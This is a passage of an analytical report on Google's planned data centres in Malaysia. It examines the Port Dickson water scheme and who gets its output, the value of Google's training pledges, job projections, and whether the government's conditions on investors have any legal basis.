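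Local effects also explain why people object to an industry that uses such a small share of the water. Reuters describes protests over a data-centre complex in southern Johor as the first of their kind in Malaysia, with resistance coming to a head in February 2026. In Selangor the argument is more about who benefits, and in April the opposition Socialist Party criticised a RM1.75 billion hyperscale project there for putting corporations ahead of communities. These disputes are evidence of political strain, but they do not by themselves show that data centres have left anyone without tap water.

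Johor has responded with tighter screening. Since April 2024, a committee of 20 agencies has reviewed each project's water and electricity needs before the developer can seek planning permission. In late 2025 the state banned the two most water-intensive categories of data centre, which could need up to 50 million litres a day. A single site using that much would take more than twice the volume Johor has approved for all 19 operating centres combined, so the ban probably protected the supply more than any cuts to smaller requests.

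Selangor's government has given similar assurances with fewer figures. In August it denied that data centres were putting pressure on household water and credited early screening, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre demand in S'gor doesn't place pressure on domestic water supply* (2026). The Star's *Amirudin* (2026) reports that a month later it promised to approve only projects with guaranteed water and electricity. The promise is sensible, but its value depends on how the state calculates how much water and electricity is available.

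The federal trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 15 October that state governments "get excited about calling in data centres" and "don't calculate how much water is actually available". He said he had repeatedly urged them to be careful before making commitments to investors. Johari had a political reason to blame the states, since his own ministry helps to approve the investments. But he was contradicting other officials' reassurances, and he was in a position to know how states negotiate.

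Charles Santiago, by then the former head of SPAN, said a deputy minister's concerns suggested that the government had not planned the whole system carefully before going ahead, and he warned of costs to the public (Palansamy, 2026, *Ex-Span chief questions data centre water source plan, warns of public costs*). If the state builds new reservoirs, treatment works and pipes for data centres that never arrive, other customers or taxpayers may have to pay for the unused capacity.

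By late November the government had moved towards making companies responsible for their water supply. Two days before Anwar's television interview, Saidina (2026), in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup*, reported that new data centres would not get permission if the company could not ensure enough water and this might affect household supplies. A developer could meet that test by using less water, finding a source other than the public network, or paying to expand the supply.

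## What is Google building, and who gets the water?

Google has one data centre running in Malaysia and plans three more campuses, including one at Port Dickson, on the coast of Negeri Sembilan state. At Port Dickson, Google is paying US$160 million (RM651 million) for a reservoir and a treatment plant that will supply both the campus and the public. The plant will be able to produce 65 million litres a day (MLD), but Google has not disclosed how much of that the campus will take. The only published split, from the construction company Gamuda in January 2025, reserves three-quarters of the water for the data centre and a quarter for households.

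### From one data centre to four

In May 2024 Google committed US$2 billion to its first data centre in Malaysia and a cloud region, which is a group of local facilities whose computing power it rents out. Google Cloud's *Advancing Malaysia Together* (2024) lists large companies, start-ups and public bodies as the intended customers.

Google's data centre occupies a 51-hectare site at Elmina Business Park in Selangor, the state around Kuala Lumpur. In 2024, Google's affiliate Pearl Computing Malaysia signed a RM5.6 billion deal for a unit of Sime Darby Property to build data centres and lease them to Pearl (Free Malaysia Today, *Google unit awards data centre contract to Gamuda*). Sime Darby Property owns the business park, so Google is probably a tenant there. *Can Selangor Handle the Data Centre Boom?* (Mohamed and Al Muzayen, 2025) cites an investment bank's figures of 100 MW for the first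 phase and another 200 to 250 MW for a possible second.

On 4 November 2026, at the event where Anwar spoke of strict environmental conditions, Google announced that it planned to invest US$15 billion (RM61 billion) over the next two years, in effect 2027 and 2028 (Nizam and Abd. Halim, 2026, *Google labur RM61 bilion*). That averages US$7.5 billion a year, almost four times the entire 2024 commitment. Elmina was already live by then. The new campuses are planned for Port Dickson and for Puncak Alam and Serendah, both in Selangor (SoyaCincau, 2026, *Google to build new data centres in Port Dickson, Puncak Alam, Serendah*).

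Google's two commitments may not add up to US$17 billion of investment, because some of the same spending may be in both totals. *Google Expands Malaysian Data Centre Footprint With New Port Dickson Project* (Kamel, 2025) described Port Dickson as part of the original US$2 billion, and the campus also appears in the 2026 announcement.

Gamuda has won two contracts for data-centre buildings at Port Dickson. EdgeProp reported the first, worth RM1.72 billion, in April 2026, and The Star's *Gamuda bags RM1.71bil data centre job in Port Dickson* (2026) covers the second. Gamuda described the client only as a US multinational, but it is very likely Google, because Gamuda had sold Google's affiliate a large site there a year earlier. Together the contracts come to about 6% of the US$15 billion (RM61 billion). They cover the buildings and their mechanical and electrical systems, but not servers and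 chips. Malaysia would import most of those, so a good part of the US$15 billion will probably never pass through the Malaysian economy.

Google says the Port Dickson campus will support services such as Search, Maps and Chrome. The state's chief minister, Aminuddin Harun, had earlier called it an AI data centre. Both can be true, since Google uses AI in its ordinary products. The company has also promised to pay for all the campus's electricity and for the infrastructure that directly connects it to the grid. The second promise is more valuable, because any customer should expect to pay for its own electricity.

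### Elmina relies on the public supply

When Google broke ground on its first Malaysian data centre, at Elmina, it said the site would use water cooling (Google, 2024). It later asked Air Selangor for treated water, a more conventional source. Air Selangor's chief executive, Adam Saffian Ghazali, confirmed the request to Mohamed and Al Muzayen but kept the volume confidential, saying only that "it represents a substantial demand".

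One estimate is that a 350 MW site would use about 7 million litres of water a day (MLD), based on the International Energy Agency's average of 2 MLD for a 100 MW data centre in the United States. The Malaysian central bank's comparison implies up to 3.8 MLD per 100 MW, or about 13 MLD for the same site. Either amount is small beside Air Selangor's total supply of roughly 5,300 MLD, but could still matter to the district around the site.

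Mohd Faris Mohd Razali, who lives near Elmina, worried that the project might have been promised an uninterrupted supply in a state where water cuts are common. SPAN's chief executive, Ahmad Faizal Abdul Rahman, warned that diverting a lot of treated water to data centres could make supplies less secure for other users, but he trusted Air Selangor to approve a project only if there was enough water.

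Air Selangor answered that its plants could produce 6,300 million litres a day (MLD), leaving about 1,000 MLD to spare. It expected the 50 data-centre sites in Selangor, including Google's, to need about 250 MLD in total. That would use a quarter of the spare capacity, which also has to cover breakdowns and pollution. Four planned plants would add 2,730 MLD by 2031, so Air Selangor's case is fairly strong if it builds them on time.

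But treatment capacity is useful only if the rivers have enough water to treat. Mohamed and Al Muzayen place Elmina in Gombak, a district where Malaysia's national water research institute projects a water stress index of 0.99 by 2030. The index compares how much water people use with how much is naturally available. MITI's guidelines encourage data-centre operators to choose areas with an index below 0.8.

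Giorgio Fortunato, Google's head of clean energy and power in the Asia-Pacific region, responded that the company assesses the risk of water scarcity before it builds, chooses cooling technology to suit local conditions and looks for alternatives to fresh water. At Elmina, however, Google had asked for drinking water. Fortunato's account of how the company plans a site is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Mohd Faris's question about who would get water first in a shortage.

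The shared water scheme Google announced on 2 November 2026 is in Negeri Sembilan, so it will not add to Selangor's supply, although Selangor has the running data centre and two of the three new campuses.

### How the Port Dickson scheme will work

Google is funding a reservoir that will store water from the Linggi River. It is an off-river reservoir, which sits beside a river instead of damming it. It will collect rain and surplus river water when the flow is high, and Google expects this to reduce flooding nearby. The fullest account of the plan is Astro Awani's *Google peruntuk RM651 juta bagi pembangunan infrastruktur air guna sama* (2026).

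Raw water will then go to the new treatment plant, and pipelines will carry the treated water to the campus's service reservoir, a holding tank that keeps taps and cooling systems supplied when demand rises or the plant stops briefly. The plant will also supply homes and businesses, but Gamuda's description of its contract, quoted in The Star's *Gamuda inks deals worth RM1.46bil for land disposal, date centre works* (2025), mentions pipelines to the campus and none to the public network. The state's water operator, Syarikat Air Negeri Sembilan (SAINS), may connect the plant to its own pipes, but someone would have to pay for that link too.

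When the river is low, the plant can draw on the reservoir. Google says this will protect the local community's supply without disturbing the river's natural flow. The operator can also treat stored water when the river is too polluted to use.

Neither Google nor Gamuda gives the reservoir's volume in their descriptions, and that volume determines how long it could keep the plant running. Running the plant at full output for 30 days would take almost 2 billion litres, before losses in treatment and evaporation. A reservoir 10 metres deep would have to cover about 20 hectares to hold that much.

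The Linggi also supplies an existing public treatment plant. In 2022 the state set aside RM25 million to deal with frequent water disruptions around Port Dickson, and Malay Mail reported that the repairs included a new screen at the Sungai Linggi plant. The new plant would need about 0.75 cubic metres of river water a second to run at full output without using the reservoir. Whether this affects the existing plant depends on the river's flow and the new intake's location. Storing water when the river is high avoids most of the problem, but only if the operator does not take too much at other times.

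Menteri Besar Negeri Sembilan Incorporated (MBINS), the statutory body that holds assets for the state government, will own the scheme when it is finished. SAINS will manage the plant, according to w.media's *Negeri Sembilan’s first two data centers construction on track* (2025). This arrangement suits Google, which needs water but has no obvious reason to run a public utility. It also protects the state if Google shrinks the campus or leaves, because the plant could supply other customers.

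### Two sums for overlapping work

The first contract came on 30 December 2024, when a Gamuda subsidiary agreed to buy 389 acres (about 158 hectares) of farmland at Port Dickson for RM424.4 million. In January 2025 Gamuda signed a memorandum of understanding with MBINS to build the 65 MLD plant. Gamuda's *389-acre Data Centre Campus Breaks Ground in Negeri Sembilan* describes both deals without naming Google.

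On 2 May 2025 Gamuda signed two agreements with Pearl Computing, which Google owns through Raiden APAC. Under the first, Gamuda sold Pearl the land for RM455.2 million, about RM31 million more than Gamuda's purchase price. Under the second, Pearl hired Gamuda to prepare the site and build the infrastructure outside it for a fixed price of RM1.01 billion, according to Gamuda's *Disposal Of Approximately 389 Acres Of Land Plots In Port Dickson* (2025). This infrastructure is the treatment plant, the pipelines to the campus and the off-river storage.

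Google announced its RM651 million for water 18 months later, for a plant with the same capacity, kind of reservoir and builder. The RM651 million is most likely the water-related part of the RM1.01 billion contract, which would leave about RM358 million for earthworks, but neither company has published a breakdown that confirms this. Google could have added money after 2025, or its figure could include costs outside Gamuda's contract.

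Adding the two sums to get RM1.66 billion would therefore probably count the waterworks twice. Part of the RM1.01 billion also pays to level Google's own land, so not all of it is a contribution to Malaysia's water supply.

### What RM651 million buys

At RM651 million for 65 MLD, the cost is about RM10 million per MLD of capacity. Negeri Sembilan had planned to pay much less per MLD for the second phase of its Ngoi-Ngoi treatment plant. The Sun's *Construction of Sg. Ngoi-ngoi Phase 2 LRA to begin next month* gives a budget of RM295 million for 150 MLD, or about RM2 million per MLD.

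The fivefold difference does not show that Google is overpaying. Ngoi-Ngoi's price is older, and the report mentions no off-river storage. The larger plant also benefits from economies of scale, and a second phase can often share roads, pipes and an intake with the first. At Ngoi-Ngoi's rate, a 65 MLD plant would cost about RM128 million. If a similar figure applied to Port Dickson, most of the RM651 million would be going on pipelines, higher building costs and storage, the part of the scheme that matters most in a dry year.

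The US$160 million water contract is equal to about 1.1% of the US$15 billion Google has announced. This only compares their size, because the contract came earlier and the larger sum covers several campuses. A company planning to spend that much still has a strong commercial reason to pay for a reliable water supply, since it would lose far more from a campus of expensive chips standing idle than it could save by doing without a reservoir.

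### Who gets the 65 million litres?

At the average household use of 228 litres per person a day, all 65 MLD would be enough for about 285,000 people. The number who benefit will depend on the campus's share:

| Share taken by the campus | Campus (MLD) | Public (MLD) | People the public share could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 16.25 | 48.75 | 214,000 |
| Half | 32.5 | 32.5 | 143,000 |
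| Three-quarters (Gamuda, January 2025) | 48.75 | 16.25 | 71,000 |
| All | 65 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are based on every litre reaching a home. If a quarter of the public share leaked, Gamuda's split would supply about 53,000 people instead of 71,000.

Google has described the arrangement more loosely. Xinhua's *Google invests 160 mln USD in Malaysia's water infrastructure* (2026) says that the plant will serve the campus "while increasing water availability for public use". That description fits any of the first three rows of the table. The January 2025 memorandum is more precise, but it is between Gamuda and MBINS, and such documents usually record the parties' intentions without binding them. The split may have changed when Google's affiliate signed its own contract in May.

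If the split still holds, three-quarters of the "shared" infrastructure is for Google's own use. Dividing the cost the same way would put about US$120 million towards the campus's supply and US$40 million towards the public's. The public may get more than its US$40 million share, because the state will own the whole plant and the reservoir could reduce flooding. Still, treating the full US$160 million as a gift to local residents would be misleading.

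Three-quarters of the output, or 48.75 MLD, is a very large supply for one campus. Johor has approved less than half as much treated water for all 19 of its operating data centres. Based on the central bank's figure for data-centre water use, 48.75 MLD could cool about 1.3 GW of computers, which is more power than all the data centres on TNB's network were using in early 2026.

The size of the site makes that demand less surprising. The Port Dickson land is about three times the area of Elmina. If Google built on it as densely as the investment bank expected at Elmina, the campus would reach roughly 0.9 to 1.1 GW. It would need 35 to 41 MLD of water at the central bank's rate, or about 19 to 22 MLD at the International Energy Agency's US average. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that Gamuda's split allows for a complete campus with evaporative cooling and some margin. Actual use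 could be far lower for years, which would benefit the public if SAINS could send the unused water to other customers.

### Who comes first in a drought?

An average-year split doesn't settle what happens when there is too little water for everyone. Google says the stored water will keep the community's supply secure, and Gamuda says the campus's share will "ensure uninterrupted service" there, but both can be true only while the reservoir has enough water.

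If a drought halved the plant's output to 32.5 MLD and households came first, they would get their full 16.25 MLD under Gamuda's split. The campus would get the other 16.25 MLD, a third of its normal allocation. If the campus came first, it could take all the water and still be short. An equal percentage cut would leave about 8 MLD for the public and 24 MLD for the campus. Google's announcement does not set an order of priority, so it is impossible to tell which of these outcomes the agreements allow. State ownership of the plant may give Negeri Sembilan some control, but a supply contract could limit that control.

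Officials have also given different accounts of how scarce water is. *N. Sembilan Seeks Federal Support To Expedite Linggi ORS, Sabo Dam Projects* (Bernama, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Aminuddin warned that Negeri Sembilan faced a raw-water crisis by 2030 unless it acted immediately. He was speaking at an event with Anwar, where he asked for federal help to speed up the Sabo Dam and off-river storage on the Linggi. Less than three months later he told a business lunch that the state had enough water for current and future development, including data centres. *Negeri Sembilan ensures water, clean energy readiness for data-centre, tech growth* (Amin, 2025) reports that he pointed to the plant Gamuda was building, though he gave its capacity as 67 MLD.

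The two statements are easier to reconcile if the second assumed the new waterworks would be ready in time. Aminuddin was also addressing different audiences, asking the federal government for money in March and trying to attract investors in June. Google's position is closer to his June statement. Drew Byrnes, who leads its infrastructure and energy work in the Asia-Pacific region, said the company's assessment had found no high risk of scarcity or depletion in local water sources. He linked the funding to Google's worldwide goal of replenishing more fresh water than it uses.

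It is unclear whether Google is paying for the same Linggi reservoir that Aminuddin wanted federal help to build. If it is, the company's money may spare taxpayers a large cost. If the projects are separate, both will depend on the same river, and each will have less surplus water to collect.

In April 2025, the state assembly member for Lukut, a constituency near Port Dickson, asked the assembly how the state's long-term water supply would cope with the data centre. Aminuddin cited the new treatment plant and promised to be careful about approving more data centres, according to *Two Data Centres Currently In Development In Negeri Sembilan* (Kamel, 2025). The plant will add capacity, but how much this helps the member's constituents depends on how much of the water is for them.

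### Running costs and completion dates

Once the plant is built, SAINS will have to pay for staff, chemicals, repairs and the electricity to pump water. The published accounts do not explain how it will recover that money from Google. Households need not subsidise the campus if it pays a price that covers its share of these costs, but SAINS may have to recover the shortfall elsewhere if Google gets cheap water in return for funding the construction. Google has said its commitment to the state will last through decades of operation, but that is too general to count as a promise to pay for running the plant.

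The completion dates are uncertain too. In May 2025 Gamuda expected to finish the plant in the second quarter of 2027 and the off-river storage in the last quarter of 2028. Google's announcement in November 2026 gave no completion date for either.

If the original schedule still holds, the first Port Dickson building will be finished in early 2028, about nine months before the reservoir. The second is due by mid-2028. Until the reservoir is ready, the plant will have to take water directly from the river, even in dry weather. Google will probably install its servers in stages, so the campus should need relatively little water at first. A short delay to the reservoir would therefore be manageable, but a delay of several years would be much more serious.

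## What training and jobs do Malaysians get?

Google has promised to train 800,000 Malaysians over five years, but its three new campuses will probably employ only about a thousand people directly. Nearly all the trainees will have to use what they learn elsewhere. Most of the training Google has offered so far consists of introductory online courses, which may be useful in an office but do not qualify anyone as an engineer.

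### What "training" can mean

Companies and ministers use the word "training" for very different things. A short course in AI tools takes hours or weeks, and might teach an office worker to draft a report with a chatbot or analyse sales figures. Technician training prepares people to run a data centre, which involves replacing failed servers, maintaining chillers and testing backup power. It usually takes months or years and includes practice on real equipment. Advanced engineering or research training is for people who will design data centres or build AI models. It normally requires a degree followed by several years of work with experienced colleagues.

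Adding a student to an online course costs almost nothing, whereas training a technician requires an instructor and machines to practise on. A company can therefore promise hundreds of thousands of places in short courses for less than it would spend on training a few thousand technicians.

### What Google has offered

| Programme | Places | Content and level | Partners or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
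| Go Cloud (2023) | Target of 300,000 by 2026 | Free online courses in generative AI, data analytics and cloud-based office tools | CloudMile and Trainocate |
| Gemilang (under way by 2023) | 31,000 scholarships awarded | Professional certificates for entry-level jobs | Educational institutions and nonprofits |
| Gemini Academy and Experience AI (2024) | "Thousands" | AI literacy | Teachers and students |
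| Pledge at Universiti Malaya (November 2026) | 800,000 over five years | A mixture, including vocational students | Polytechnics and vocational institutions |

Go Cloud was part of the collaboration that Google and the Malaysian government announced in November 2023. It has five "learning paths", each a set of online courses. People who complete all five earn digital badges for their résumés, plus 30 days' access to further material. Gemilang offers more in-depth training. It gives poorer Malaysians free places on Google Career Certificates, which prepare people for entry-level work in fields such as IT support, data analytics and digital marketing. Google generally advertises these certificates as three to six months of part-time study.

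The school programmes aim to help teachers explain AI and use it responsibly, according to Fintech News Malaysia. They are worthwhile if Malaysia wants its children to understand AI, but any effect on jobs is years away.

The best available figure for results comes from Ruth Porat, Google's president and chief investment officer. She said in October 2024 that the company had trained 355,000 Malaysians in digital skills since 2019, according to a report carried by MIDA. Because the count starts four years before Go Cloud did, it does not show whether that programme was on course for its own target. It also measures attendance, which is much less informative than the number of people who finished a course and then found better-paid work.

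Google pledged in 2026 to train 800,000 people, an average of 160,000 a year over the five-year period given in *Google commits another US$15 billion to expand data centre operations in Malaysia* (Lee, 2026). That is more than twice its yearly average since 2019. Astro Awani reported that Anwar welcomed the pledge at Universiti Malaya and said it would include students at polytechnics and technical and vocational colleges. Those students are the most likely to become data-centre technicians, but the courses they take may not be technical. A polytechnic student would count towards the 800,000 after either a semester on cooling systems or an afternoon learning to write prompts.

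Google also announced clean-energy training alongside the Port Dickson waterworks. This would count as technician training if it qualified people to install or maintain equipment, but as a short course if it only introduced the subject.

The company gave a better idea of its more technical training in August 2026. In The Star's *Google's Malaysian play* (2026), Ken Siah, who works on infrastructure market development for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, described three kinds of programme:

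- operational and safety training, which is compulsory for all employees and contractors
- college and university courses in AI and data-centre operations, designed around what the industry needs
- science and technology teaching for younger students, through partners such as Arus Academy in Kuala Lumpur

The college and university courses could do the most to produce technicians and engineers. Google would have to provide the safety training even if the government didn't require it, because untrained people cannot safely work around high-voltage equipment.

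### Would this satisfy Anwar's condition?

When Anwar made high-skilled training a prerequisite in April, he said, "We do not accept just bare minimum training", according to Bernama's *Foreign Tech Companies Must Provide Training For Local Talent*. He wanted training that would give Malaysia an edge. By that standard, a short course in AI tools or compulsory safety training would not be enough. Short courses are available in almost every country, so they give Malaysia no particular advantage.

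Technician training is probably the least that would meet the condition. The government classes most data-centre jobs as high-skilled, and Malaysia will need people to fill them. But Anwar also asked every university to set up an AI unit, department or faculty so that Malaysians would become "leaders" in the technology as well as users. Technician training would not achieve that, because Malaysians can run foreign companies' data centres well without learning to design one or build an AI model. To meet that goal, Google would have to offer something like research posts, doctoral funding or senior engineering jobs in Malaysia.

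Far fewer places would also be needed. Google would do more to meet Anwar's stated aim by paying for 500 engineers and researchers over five years than by adding another 100,000 people to an introductory course.

The government could make the training condition more precise by setting a minimum course length, a qualification and a number of graduates. It may have less leverage over Google than over some other investors, because Google says it is not seeking local tax breaks, which Malaysia could tie to training.

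### The government's own programmes

The government is also paying for introductory training. On 28 July 2026 Anwar announced a national AI programme for people aged 18 to 30, starting on 31 August. Participants who complete set courses in subjects including AI safety, generative AI and cloud computing get a free three-month subscription to mainstream AI software. The first phase has about 100,000 places, according to a Xinhua report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *马来西亚拟推出“全民人工智能计划”* (2026).

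Requiring the course first is sensible because people are more likely to use the software well if they know what it can do and where it goes wrong. But three months is a short time, and afterwards participants will have to pay, use a free version or stop, so the programme also gives AI companies a large group of potential customers. The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026) reported that Anwar urged people to embrace the offer and not lose out by resisting the technology.

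In August the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that Rakyat Digital, a government learning platform, would offer Malaysians more than 16,000 courses and certifications from the online education company Coursera, free within a three-month window. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that the platform would also have an "AI Builders Hub". The name suggests that it will teach people to build AI applications as well as use chatbots.

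These programmes make Google's introductory courses less valuable as a concession. A Malaysian who can learn data analytics free on a government platform gains little from a second free course on the same subject. A training condition could add more by requiring investors to provide experience inside a working hyperscale data centre, which the government cannot so easily provide itself.

In November, Utusan Malaysia's *5 juta rakyat Malaysia disasar bersedia AI menjelang 2030* (2026) reported a national target of five million "AI-ready" Malaysians by 2030, about one in seven of the population. Google's 800,000 would equal 16% of that if every trainee counted, although the company's five-year period runs into 2031. The national target almost has to rely on short courses, because Malaysia could not give five million people technician or research training in four years.

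The government has done some preparation for technical jobs. In 2025 its agency TalentCorp held two workshops with the industry to map the skills needed across the life of a data centre. Colleges could use the results to design courses.

### How the other companies compare

Microsoft promised in May 2024 to train 200,000 Malaysians in AI skills and set up a national AI centre of excellence, as part of a US$2.2 billion investment reported by Fortune (2024). That is about 91,000 trainees per billion dollars, compared with 53,000 for Google's US$15 billion pledge, though the comparison is weaker if the two companies' courses differ in length. The centre could also support advanced work if it employs researchers rather than mainly demonstrating products.

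Amazon, which opened a Malaysian cloud region in 2024, also offers free cloud courses. All three companies sell cloud services and gain when more people know how to use them, so they have a reason to offer courses without any government condition. The courses can still be useful to Malaysians.

### How many people does a data centre employ?

Published job figures for data centres differ enormously:

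| Projection | Investment | Jobs | Jobs per RM1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 approved projects (2026) | RM225.97 billion | 4,053 | 18 |
| Google's new campuses, once running (2026) | RM61 billion | More than 9,000 a year | About 148 |
| Google's new investment, wider estimate (2026) | RM61 billion | 37,000 a year | About 607 |
| Google's first investment, by 2030 (2024) | RM9.4 billion | 26,500 | About 2,800 |

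The highest ratio is more than 150 times the lowest, so these projections cannot all cover the same kind of job. The lowest comes from *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan* (Sumali, 2026), which covers the projects that the Digital Ministry described to parliament in October. That projection averages 150 jobs per project, or one for every RM56 million invested, and probably includes only jobs at the data centres. About 87% of the jobs are high-skilled.

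Google says its new campuses will "sustain" more than 9,000 local jobs a year, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Google unveils $15 billion data centre investment in Malaysia* (2026). That figure almost certainly includes people who work outside the campuses. Google says each job inside its Elmina data centre will generate nine more across the local economy. If it used the same ratio for the new campuses, about 900 of the 9,000 jobs would be inside them. Applying the government's rate of 18 jobs per RM1 billion to Google's RM61 billion investment gives about 1,100. The two methods use different sources and give similar answers, so an estimate of about a thousand direct jobs looks reasonable.

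The approved projects would provide roughly one permanent job per megawatt. The 27 projects average 150 jobs each, and TNB's planned supply averages 125 MW per operating site. If the new projects are similar in size to the operating sites, they will average 1.2 jobs per megawatt. Google's ratio could be lower, because Port Dickson alone may have room for about 1,000 MW and Google's thousand staff would be spread over three campuses.

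*Pelaburan RM61b Google buka 37,000 peluang pekerjaan setiap tahun* (Abd. Halim and Nizam, 2026) gives Utusan Malaysia's larger estimate for Google, 37,000 jobs a year, alongside an average contribution of US$1.1 billion a year. Dividing that contribution by 37,000 gives about US$30,000 per job, close to what an average Malaysian worker adds to the economy. The jobs figure may therefore be an economy-wide estimate that includes construction and suppliers. "A year" probably means that the investment would support 37,000 jobs in a typical year, rather than create another 37,000 every year.

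The 2024 projection of 26,500 jobs is the hardest to accept as a count of data-centre jobs. It came from an evaluation that Google commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta, and GovInsider's *Google announces US$2 billion investment in Malaysia* reports that the evaluation covered Google's programmes as well as the investment. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the trade minister, nevertheless spoke of 26,000 "highly skilled jobs" over five years in MIDA's *Google a big boost for economic growth* (2024). Google now plans to hire "hundreds" of permanent staff at Elmina. Even if it hired 900 and each of them supported nine outside jobs, the total would be only 9,000, and some of the outside jobs would be in catering. Most of the 26,500 must come from construction, the training programmes and businesses that use Google's services.

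At the 2024 ratio of jobs to investment, Google's US$15 billion would support almost 200,000 jobs, but the company itself projects only 9,000. R. Ramanan, the human resources minister, was therefore right to tell parliament in October that jobs do not rise in proportion to announced investment. Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026) reports his explanation that data centres spend much of their money on equipment, electrical infrastructure and cooling. He did not give the total number of jobs created so far, which would have been the best check on these projections.

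### Pay, and who gets the jobs

Data-centre work seems to pay well. BCG, a consultancy, estimates technicians earn about twice the national median income. Google says wages in its 9,000 jobs will average 45% above the national median. Google's lower figure makes sense if its total includes cleaners and caterers as well as engineers.

Google compares an average with a median, which makes the pay look a little better than it is. High earners pull Malaysia's average wage roughly 30% above its median, so a job that pays 45% more than the median pays only about 12% more than the average, which is still good but not exceptional.

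Siah told The Star that Google had had "no issue finding and hiring local talent". This is encouraging for Malaysian applicants, but it is a general statement, and "local jobs" may include some held by foreigners who live in Malaysia. Siah's statement also weakens the case that Google needs to train many people to staff its own buildings. If qualified Malaysians are already available, the training condition will achieve little unless it serves the rest of the economy.

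With unemployment at 2.9% in early 2026, many of Google's recruits will presumably leave other jobs. They may earn and learn more, but their old employers will have to replace them, so a thousand new posts may not reduce unemployment by a thousand people. The benefit would be greater if Google hired skilled people who had been laid off. More than half of the workers laid off in Malaysia from 2021 to 2025 were high-skilled, so some should be suitable.

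Building a data centre employs more people than running one, but for a shorter time. Google cites thousands of temporary roles at Elmina. Malaysian building sites depend heavily on migrant workers, however, so citizens will not fill all of these jobs.

### Do suppliers make up for the small workforce?

Critics say that data centres employ few people once construction ends. Google mainly responds that on-site staff are only a small part of the employment involved. The company says it buys components and maintenance services locally wherever it can, and lists server racks, engineering advice, on-site dining and clean-energy projects among its local contracts.

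Local builders have benefited. Gamuda's contracts for the Port Dickson land preparation, waterworks and data-centre buildings total about RM4.4 billion. Sime Darby Property's RM5.6 billion deal at Elmina brings the total for the two Malaysian groups to about RM10 billion. They will pass some of this to subcontractors and foreign equipment makers, and the lease income will arrive over many years.

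The claim of nine outside jobs for every inside one can mislead, because a data centre that hires contractors for maintenance, security and food will have a high ratio just by employing so few people itself. If Google moved 100 contractors onto its own payroll, the ratio would fall without anyone gaining or losing work. The total number of jobs is therefore a better measure, and 9,000 jobs is a small number for RM61 billion. It equals about 0.05% of Malaysia's workforce of roughly 17 million.

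BCG estimates that the whole industry could create far more permanent jobs, between 130,000 and 190,000 by 2030. Applying the government's rate to all RM368 billion of the investment approved in Peninsular Malaysia since 2025 gives only about 6,600 direct jobs. Google's multiplier, which is already generous, would raise that to 66,000, about half of BCG's lower figure. BCG includes construction, which explains part of the gap, but those jobs are permanent only if companies keep building data centres at a similar pace.

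The argument that data centres create jobs at suppliers is strongest for manufacturing. BCG expects data centres to attract equipment makers such as Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, and to add RM24 billion to RM32 billion of output between 2024 and 2030, an average of RM3.4 billion to RM4.6 billion a year. If each worker produced about RM120,000 of output a year, roughly the Malaysian average, this would mean 29,000 to 38,000 jobs. The true number would probably be lower, because imported chips make up much of a server's value. Even a third of that estimate would exceed the 6,600 direct jobs, and factories could keep exporting servers after Malaysia's construction boom ends.

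Malaysia has a good chance of winning some of the work of making data-centre equipment because it already has a large electronics industry. But hosting data centres does not guarantee that work. A company can ship finished servers to Johor from Taiwan or Mexico, and Malaysia can make parts for data centres elsewhere without hosting any itself. Requiring investors to buy locally would support Malaysian manufacturing more directly than a training condition, though it would raise harder questions under trade law.

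### Does the wider use of AI create more jobs?

Google also argues that cloud and AI services help Malaysian businesses grow. This effect could be much larger than employment at the data centres, since a small productivity gain across millions of workers would be worth more than a thousand good jobs. Hosting data centres in Malaysia helps some users. For example, banks and public bodies may need to keep sensitive data in the country, and nearby computers respond faster.

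People can use most of Google's services wherever the servers are. Google estimates that its products and programmes supported more than 47,900 Malaysian jobs in 2022, before it had a data centre in the country. That is almost twice as many as it later projected for its first data-centre investment there.

The gains from wider AI use are therefore a better argument for training people than for hosting more data centres. Even a short course could be worthwhile if it helps a small manufacturer cut waste or an accountant work faster. To find out whether the courses help, Google and the government would need to follow trainees for a year or two and compare their pay and employment with those of similar people who did not take the course.

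## Are the conditions written into law?

The conditions are mostly not written into law. Malaysian regulations make data centres pay for their water connections, and several states charge them a special price for water. But no known published law, licence or tax rule obliges a foreign AI investor to build waterworks for the public or to train Malaysians. The training condition appears only in Anwar's speeches.

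The water condition has more backing than the training condition, but ministers have described it inconsistently. On 13 October 2026, the deputy water minister, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, told parliament that the government might require data centres to manage their own water supplies and was "constantly reviewing this issue" (Sheik Mazrul, *Govt mulls requiring data centres to manage own water supply*, 2026). Six weeks later, Anwar said Malaysia had imposed the condition.

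### Five kinds of condition

A government can impose a condition in five main ways, and the consequences of breaking it depend on which one it uses. A statute, or a regulation made under one, binds everyone it covers, and courts can punish a breach. A condition in a licence or planning permission binds the holder, and the authority can refuse or withdraw the permission. A condition on a tax incentive matters only to companies that want the incentive. A contract binds its signatories. A minister's statement binds nobody by itself, although officials who decide applications may act on it.

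| Form | Water | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or regulation | Connection charges; a 2006 power to make developers build supply systems | No published text found |
| Licence or planning term | Checks on supply; Johor's reclaimed-water rule | No published text found |
| Tax-incentive term | A target for efficient water use | No published text found |
| Negotiated contract | Gamuda's contract to build the Port Dickson plant for Google | No published text found |
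| Minister's statement | Anwar, November 2026 | Anwar, April and November 2026 |

The power in the Water Services Industry Act 2006 comes closest to what Anwar described. If SPAN or a minister had used it on Google, the requirement to build the Port Dickson waterworks would have a basis in statute. But Anwar cited no law in the reports of his interview. The known contract requires Gamuda to build the plant for Google's affiliate, but it doesn't oblige Google to build it for Malaysia. An agreement with Negeri Sembilan, which will own the plant, could contain that obligation, but no such text has been found.

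### Federal screening

A developer needs several separate approvals, and some of the applications can run in parallel:

| Step | Document and date | Test | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal screening | Ministers' statements, 2026 | Link to AI; enough power and water | Refusal |
| Tax incentive | MITI guidelines, December 2024 | Efficient use of power and water | Loss of some or all of the tax break |
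| Planning permission | Planning act of 1976; federal guideline, October 2024 | Zoning, design and utilities | Refusal |
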